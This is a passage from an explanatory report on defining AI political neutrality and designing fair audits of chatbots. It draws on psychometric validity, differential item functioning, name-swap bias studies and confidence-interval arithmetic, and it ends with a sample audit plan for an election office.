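| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leanings | Reinforces what users already think |
| System transparency | Publishing a model's known biases | Leaves the biases in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers |

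The first four techniques apply to single answers, the next three apply to a whole system, and the last applies to all the systems people can use. A developer can't adopt all eight because some conflict. For example, uniform neutrality requires a model to ignore who is asking, while reflective neutrality depends on that information.

Some arguments that neutrality is impossible prove less than they seem to. The lack of a neutral point on the spectrum is a problem for a chatbot that recommends a compromise, but a chatbot that only describes the positions doesn't have to take one. The argument about silence is stronger, and it applies mainly to abstention. In a city with no rent cap, a chatbot that never discusses caps makes the city slightly less likely to adopt one.

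Fisher and colleagues also concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. It requires only that the reasons for a rule not assume one idea of the good life is better than others. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the paper, more starkly calls true neutrality "theoretically and practically impossible."

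The narrower kind is procedural. A developer adopts rules that don't presuppose that either party is right, applies them to both in the same way, and accepts that the results may be unequal. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe such rules. Fisher is one of the authors, and they work with Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations of this kind. The rules depend on the type of prompt:

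- If a user asks for a one-sided argument, writing it well is neutral and refusing is not.
- If a question contains a false or loaded premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.
- If a question asks what someone should do, the model should present the sides without steering.
- Treating strong and weak evidence as equal is a failure.

An answer that follows the rules is rated "approximate neutrality." Two experts separately applied the rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which way the failing answers leaned was 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

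People can apply procedural rules fairly consistently, which is evidence that the rules are reliable but not that they are the right ones. The same was true of Cleary's definition. Goldfarb and colleagues say that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. This modest kind of neutrality is attainable, but choosing the rules remains a value judgment.

### Does the definition change the verdict?

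In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok and promoted as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government in 145 countries. Four AI models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased for or against their subjects. All four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though Grok found only slightly more.

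The judges' instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, for example as presenting significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion. To check whether this definition had influenced the ratings, Vlahos and colleagues removed it and had the judges rate 100 of the article pairs again. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, and 94% kept the same direction.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The new instructions still described a "fully neutral" article as one that treats controversies in a balanced way and has a neutral tone, so part of the definition remained. The judges may also have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training. A harder test would give the judges a rival definition, such as equal approval from each politician's supporters and opponents.

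The verdict does depend on which political differences one examines. Vlahos and colleagues used experts' ratings of each politician's party to estimate how ideology affected an article's slant, on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favor). The table shows the change in slant for each standard deviation of ideology:

| Party's position | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
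| Further right on economics | +0.22 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| More supportive of LGBT equality | −0.10 | +0.08 |

On economics, Grokipedia clearly favors the right, while Wikipedia shows no detectable slant. On LGBT equality, the two lean in opposite directions by similar amounts, so a reader who cared mainly about that issue would have little reason to call either neutral.

The comparison also has a base-rate problem. An accurate biography of a minister who took bribes should be less favorable than one of an honest colleague. If politicians of one ideology had worse records on average, accurate articles about them would be less favorable on average, and a judge who mistook bad facts for negative framing would report a slant. The judges saw only the articles, and the audit did not check whether the articles were accurate.

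## How should an audit of AI neutrality be built, and who should run it?

Suppose a state election office wants a chatbot to answer voters' questions about ballot measures, and a vendor reports that its model scored 95% for even-handedness. The score could be accurate but of little use to the office. If the test consisted of essays about abortion and gun control, it didn't measure how the model explains a water bond to someone inclined to vote no. The office needs an audit built around its own use of the model, run by someone trusted by the campaigns both for and against a measure.

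### Evidence for one use at a time

American test developers follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, but a revision is under way. AERA announced the revision committee in June 2024 in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, and the program for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* lists an April session on the revision. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and machine learning.

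A co-chair of the 2014 committee explained in AERA's *Essential Guidance and Key Developments in a New Era of Testing* (2014) that "a test is not valid in itself." Each use of the scores needs its own evidence, and a use with serious consequences needs more. A developer must supply evidence for the uses it recommends, and a buyer who uses the scores for something else must supply evidence for that use. Similarly, an AI vendor may have good evidence that its model writes even-handed essays, but that evidence doesn't show that the model is even-handed about ballot measures.

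The measurement theorist Michael Kane adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones (Kane 2013, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*). "This model is politically neutral" is an extremely ambitious claim. The election office could check a much narrower one, such as "This model explains ballot measures equally well to supporters and opponents."

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that neutrality has no clear definition, so political bias can't have one either. Political scientists instead measure ideology, defined by patterns in the positions someone expresses. An auditor could do the same and report that a model's positions resemble those of, say, moderate Democrats in Congress, without calling any position neutral. That description would be useful, but the election office needs a standard to decide whether to buy the model,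 and it can set one for this task even if nobody can define neutrality in general.

Fairness has several parts in the 2014 edition. Banerjee, in *Test Fairness in Second Language Assessment*, lists four, which an AI audit could adapt as follows:

- Equal treatment during testing. Every vendor's model gets the same conditions. Anthropic's 2025 comparison fell short here, because only some of the models had hidden instructions.
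- No measurement bias. The grader model holds answers for both sides to the same standard.
- Equal access to what the test measures. Each model gets a real chance to show what it can do, which a 30-word limit may prevent.
- A valid interpretation for the intended purpose. The score supports the decision the office is going to make.

### Writing the claim as an argument

Kane's method is to write down every step between the test responses and the final decision, then look for evidence against each step. Banerjee describes six steps, and an extension by the language-testing researcher Xiaoming Xi, who asks at each one what could make the scores less valid for some group. For the election office, the argument might look like this:

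| Step | What has to be true | What could refute it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain description | The prompts resemble voters' questions | Voters ask what a yes vote does, but the test asks for essays | Compare the prompts with real questions |
| Evaluation | The scoring is accurate for both sides | The grader marks one side's answers more harshly | Have people from both sides grade a sample |
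| Generalization | Other prompts would give a similar score | Rewording a prompt changes the result | Use many wordings and measures |
| Explanation | The score reflects how the model treats the two sides | Unequal answers come from ordinary inconsistency | Add nonpolitical control pairs |
| Extrapolation | The model behaves the same way with voters | It drifts toward the user's view in long conversations | Test long conversations and sample real ones |
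| Utilization | The score is a good basis for the decision | The office relies on an old score after an update | Retest, and limit what the score may support |

Strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. Doubling the number of prompts would help with generalization, but it wouldn't show whether a model that is fair in one answer stays fair after 20 messages.

### What to hold equal

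Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares how people from different groups but with equal ability do on the same question. Whitmer and Beiting (2024) point out in *Modernizing AI Analysis in Education Contexts* that AI used in educational assessment has no comparable routine check. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological testing methods to AI, calls the use of DIF to compare families of models "still nascent."

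The main difficulty is deciding what should replace ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran into it when they tested about 100 fairly small language models on translated mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. They used item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

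1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

If models do worse in Swahili, they may know less Swahili, or the Swahili questions may be harder. To separate the two, Dhar and colleagues picked the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these anchor questions to put English and each other language on a common scale, then measured how much the difficulty of each remaining question changed between the two languages. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the general-knowledge questions became significantly easier or harder relative to the anchors. For these questions, the chance of a right answer changed by about 38 percentage points.

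Political questionnaires have the same problem. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the official translations of the Political Compass and acknowledges that its main design can't separate a model's behavior from the effects of translation. An auditor who finds that a model leans further left in Spanish should therefore check the Spanish questions before attributing the difference to the model.

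However, if translation made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and the analysis would not detect the change. Matching people on their total test scores has the same limitation.

For political prompts, an auditor could hold any of these equal:

| Matching variable | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the rest of the audit | Models that lean equally overall, on one prompt | Misses a slant that all the prompts share |
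| Score on anchor prompts approved by both sides | The same, but only the anchors set the scale | The two sides may share an error |
| Performance on a nonpolitical version of the task | One model's letters about a tax and about library hours | The tasks may differ in difficulty |
| The material itself | One model's answers when only the party label changes | Works only for artificial cases |

The first two need answers from many models, so an election office choosing among three products couldn't use them. Repeating the prompts doesn't make up for having too few models. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) collected 630 answers to each of 105 prompts, but from only six models, four of which the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. Those answers are enough to distinguish the six models from one another, but not to predict how another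 model would respond.

Wachter and colleagues' more useful idea was to analyze first whether a model takes a position and then which way it leans. The ordinary version of ChatGPT 3.5, now long outdated, took no position on 93% of the statements, while the two versions with political training did so on less than 2%. The researchers conclude that ordinary models are less biased than other studies suggest. But their answer categories were four degrees of agreement and "prefer not to answer," so a balanced discussion and a flat refusal would probably have counted the same. An audit should record the two separately, because a voter would notice the difference.

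A prompt that DIF analysis flags isn't necessarily unfair. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test questions. The wording explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover. An auditor could use such a tool to find prompts that need a sensitivity review, but shouldn't delete them automatically, because the audit might then lose every prompt on a topic it should cover, such as water rights.

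### An audit with equality built in

*Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025) is a study from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops licensing exams for American doctors. It avoided the matching problem by making the material equal from the start. The study sent 2,000 prompts each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, a teacher listed two students' answers to 20 fourth-grade questions and asked which student should win a mathematics award.

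The two students always had the same total score, which was 5, 10, 15 or 20. Unless both had perfect scores, they had usually gotten different questions right, which gave the model a possible reason to choose one. Only their first names suggested race, with one common among Black women, such as Lakisha, and the other common among white women, such as Susan. Each pair of answer sheets appeared in four versions that swapped the names and the order, so neither group had better answers or came first more often.

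| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to choose | 404 | 1,433 |
| Chose the Black student | 1,061 | 291 |
| Chose the white student | 535 | 276 |
| Black students' share of the choices | 66.5% | 51.3% |

GPT-3.5 clearly favored the Black students. When asked to explain a choice, it withdrew the choice more than 90% of the time. The study found no bias in GPT-4, but GPT-4 made only 567 choices. If these were independent, its true rate of choosing the Black student could be from about 47% to 55%, so the study could have missed a modest preference in either direction. GPT-4's refusals were often sensible. For example, it declined to choose all 500 times when both students had perfect scores, which left no basis for a choice.

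The election office could borrow this design. An auditor would write a fictional road bond and tell the model in one version that the state Democratic Party supports it and Republicans oppose it, then swap the parties. The bond's costs and benefits stay the same, so a consistent change in how favorably the model describes them would be evidence of bias. The hints about party may have to be subtle. In early trials, GPT-3.5 was less likely to choose a winner when the prompt stated the students' race outright, and a model might likewise show less bias than usual when a prompt mentions parties.

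### Checking the grader

A grader model needs its own DIF check, with the quality of an answer in the place of ability. For example, a panel drawn from both sides could rate 400 answers, half for liberal positions and half for conservative ones, as strong or weak. The grader model then decides which answers pass:

| Panel's rating | Liberal answers that pass | Conservative answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
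| Strong | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Weak | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The grader is harder on conservative answers at both levels of quality. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which ETS uses for test questions, gives about −1.7 on its scale. With 400 answers, this counts as moderate differential item functioning (DIF), and with 1,600 in the same proportions it would fall in the worst category. A raw difference in pass rates would be much weaker evidence, because one side's answers might have been worse.

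Companies that score student essays by computer already compare the computer's scores with human scores for each group of students, and often treat a difference of 0.15 standard deviations as a warning sign, according to Whitmer and Beiting. An auditor could apply the same limit to the gap between a grader's scores and the panel's, separately for each side. Both checks depend on the panel, so if its members all find one style of argument more convincing, a grader that favors the same style will pass.

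### How many prompts are enough

An audit covers only a sample of what people might ask. If a model passes 35 of 36 pairs, its score is 97%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 86% to 99.5%. A score of 94% on 1,350 pairs is much more precise:

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,350) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 points either way.

This formula treats every pair as independent, but a model that mishandles one prompt about rent control will probably mishandle others. If each topic has m pairs whose results correlate at ρ, then n pairs provide only as much information as

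n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, or nine pairs per topic. If ρ were 0.2, they would be worth about 519 independent pairs, and the margin would grow to 2.0 points. With 400 topics and three pairs on each, the margin would be only 1.6 points, although the total number of pairs is smaller. Auditors should therefore spend their money on more topics rather than more prompts per topic.

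The auditor also has to report which side the failures favor. Suppose a model fails 60 of 1,200 pairs, with 40 failures favoring the yes side and 20 favoring the no side. The net tilt is 20 pairs, or 1.7% of the total. With three pairs per measure and the same correlation, the interval for the tilt runs from about 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points.

Whether an inconclusive result is acceptable depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a model passes unless the auditor finds a statistically significant tilt, a vendor benefits from a small, uninformative audit. The audit office can instead require the whole confidence interval for the tilt to lie within a stated limit, so the vendor has to show that the tilt is small. Courts faced a similar choice in employment law after *Griggs*, when they had to decide whether workers or employers should bear the burden of a test nobody had validated.

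### Developers, outsiders and panels

Test publishers check their own tests for fairness. ETS writes its own guidelines for fairness review, which base fairness on validity, and its staff can fix a question before anyone takes the test. Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* explains that the 1999 edition of the *Standards* gave developers limited responsibility for fairness and the 2014 edition expanded it. AI developers should also check their own models, since they know them best and can retrain them. But a developer that writes the definition of neutrality, the prompts and the grading instructions can favor its own model at every step without falsifying anything.

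Whitmer and Beiting propose federal funding for outside evaluators and a vendor-independent center to advise schools that buy AI tools. The evaluators could certify products that pass a series of fairness checks. Whitmer and Beiting wrote about education, but the election office is in a similar position to the school leaders they describe, who get many pitches from vendors and lack the time and training to evaluate AI tools themselves.

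Chowdhury argues in *Neutral Encoding* that financial independence isn't enough, because evaluators build their own assumptions into their tests. She cites Delphi, a research model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from Americans. The model rated it acceptable to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same. An auditor whose staff shared this double standard might never write the pair of prompts that reveals it. Chowdhury therefore wants a wider range of people to decide what the tests look for.

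For political neutrality, the obvious way to get that range is a panel with equal numbers from opposing sides. The panel could approve the definition, remove loaded prompts and grade a sample of answers. Voters would take the panel's agreement seriously because its members have opposing interests.

A panel like this can deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission often does. The commission has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and it needs four votes to act. The audit could drop any prompt that one half of the panel rejects, but then it might lose the most contested topics, and the model would look more neutral than it is. The auditor should at least publish the rejected prompts and the model's results on them. The panel also leaves out people who belong to neither side. And both sides may agree on something false, so someone else has to check the facts.

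### Secret questions and public rules

New York's 1979 truth-in-testing law required companies that sold admissions tests to file their questions with the state after reporting scores. Students could also ask for the questions, the correct answers and their own answers. Test makers objected that they could not reuse questions once the public had seen them. The association that runs the medical school admissions test sued on copyright grounds and won an injunction.

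Disclosure soon proved useful. In 1981, after students gained access to the questions on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, one of them showed that the official answer to a geometry problem about two pyramids was wrong. The correction raised about 240,000 scores. The test's experts had missed the mistake, and it is much easier to make mistakes in political prompts than in geometry problems.

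A model trained on published prompts may improve only on those prompts, whereas a student who practices on old questions usually learns some mathematics. Keeping prompts secret is also hard, because they must be sent to the developer's computers if the model runs there. The National Board of Medical Examiners used private copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that did not log the prompts or use them for training. An agency could require the same in its contract.

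The best compromise is to publish the definition, the scoring rules and some sample prompts before the audit, and most of the used prompts and their answers afterward. Each new audit would need fresh prompts, which costs money, and would reuse a few prompts kept secret from earlier audits so that scores stay comparable. DIF analysis could help detect cheating. If one developer's models do better on published prompts than other models with equal scores on the secret ones, the developer may have trained on the published set.

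### Should the government do the testing?

Federal agencies already have a contractual right to test the models they buy, and they have good reasons to use it. A government is responsible for what its chatbot tells citizens. It can demand the exact version the public will use, with the same hidden instructions, and test every vendor's model the same way. One shared audit would also cost less than a separate one for each office.

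Elected officials, or people they appoint, would decide what counts as neutral. In the example, the governor may be campaigning for one of the ballot measures. Officials could treat unwelcome facts as ideology, and vendors that depend on government contracts would have a reason to train their models to fit that view. If the definition changed after each election, vendors might have to retrain their models every few years. Confidential results would make this hard to detect.

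These objections are strongest against letting one office write the definition, run the test and impose the penalty. Government can do some of this work with less risk. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes a draft framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, released in 2026. It gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own AI evaluations. Publishing a method doesn't require officials to decide which answers are neutral. The election office could also pay for an audit and set the pass mark in advance, while an outside organization writes and scores the prompts and a two-sided panel reviews them.

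### A sample audit plan

The numbers in this plan are judgments that the election office would have to defend, and another office might reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Use | Answering voters' questions about state ballot measures, in English and Spanish |
| Claim | Supporters and opponents get equally accurate, complete and willing answers |
| System | The exact version voters will use, including its hidden instructions |
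| Main prompts | 400 past measures from many states, half of them backed mainly by liberals and half by conservatives; three pairs on each: a factual question, a request for arguments and a long conversation |
| Controls | 200 nonpolitical pairs, and 100 fictional measures with the parties' endorsements swapped |
| Translation | Two translators check the Spanish prompts independently; the auditor reports each language separately |
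| Panel | Six members from each party and four independents; members review prompts before seeing any answers |
| Facts | Nonpartisan researchers check accuracy first; equal treatment doesn't require equal length when the evidence is unequal |
| Grading | Two grader models from different developers; the panel grades 300 pairs and the auditor checks both graders for DIF |
| Refusals | Reported separately for each side; a pair fails if the model refuses only one side |
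| Pass mark | The whole 95% interval for the pass rate is above 90%, and the intervals for tilt toward yes or no, and toward either party, lie within 3 points of zero; all intervals allow for pairs that share a measure |
| Auditor | A university or testing organization with no business ties to the vendor; the office pays, and neither the office nor the vendor can block publication |
| Disclosure | Definition, scoring rules and samples beforehand; used prompts, answers and grades afterward, except for 50 secret pairs kept for the next round |
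| Appeals | The vendor has 30 days to challenge errors, and the auditor publishes the challenge and its reply |
| Repetition | A new audit before each statewide election and after each major model update, plus a monthly review of real conversations with personal details removed |
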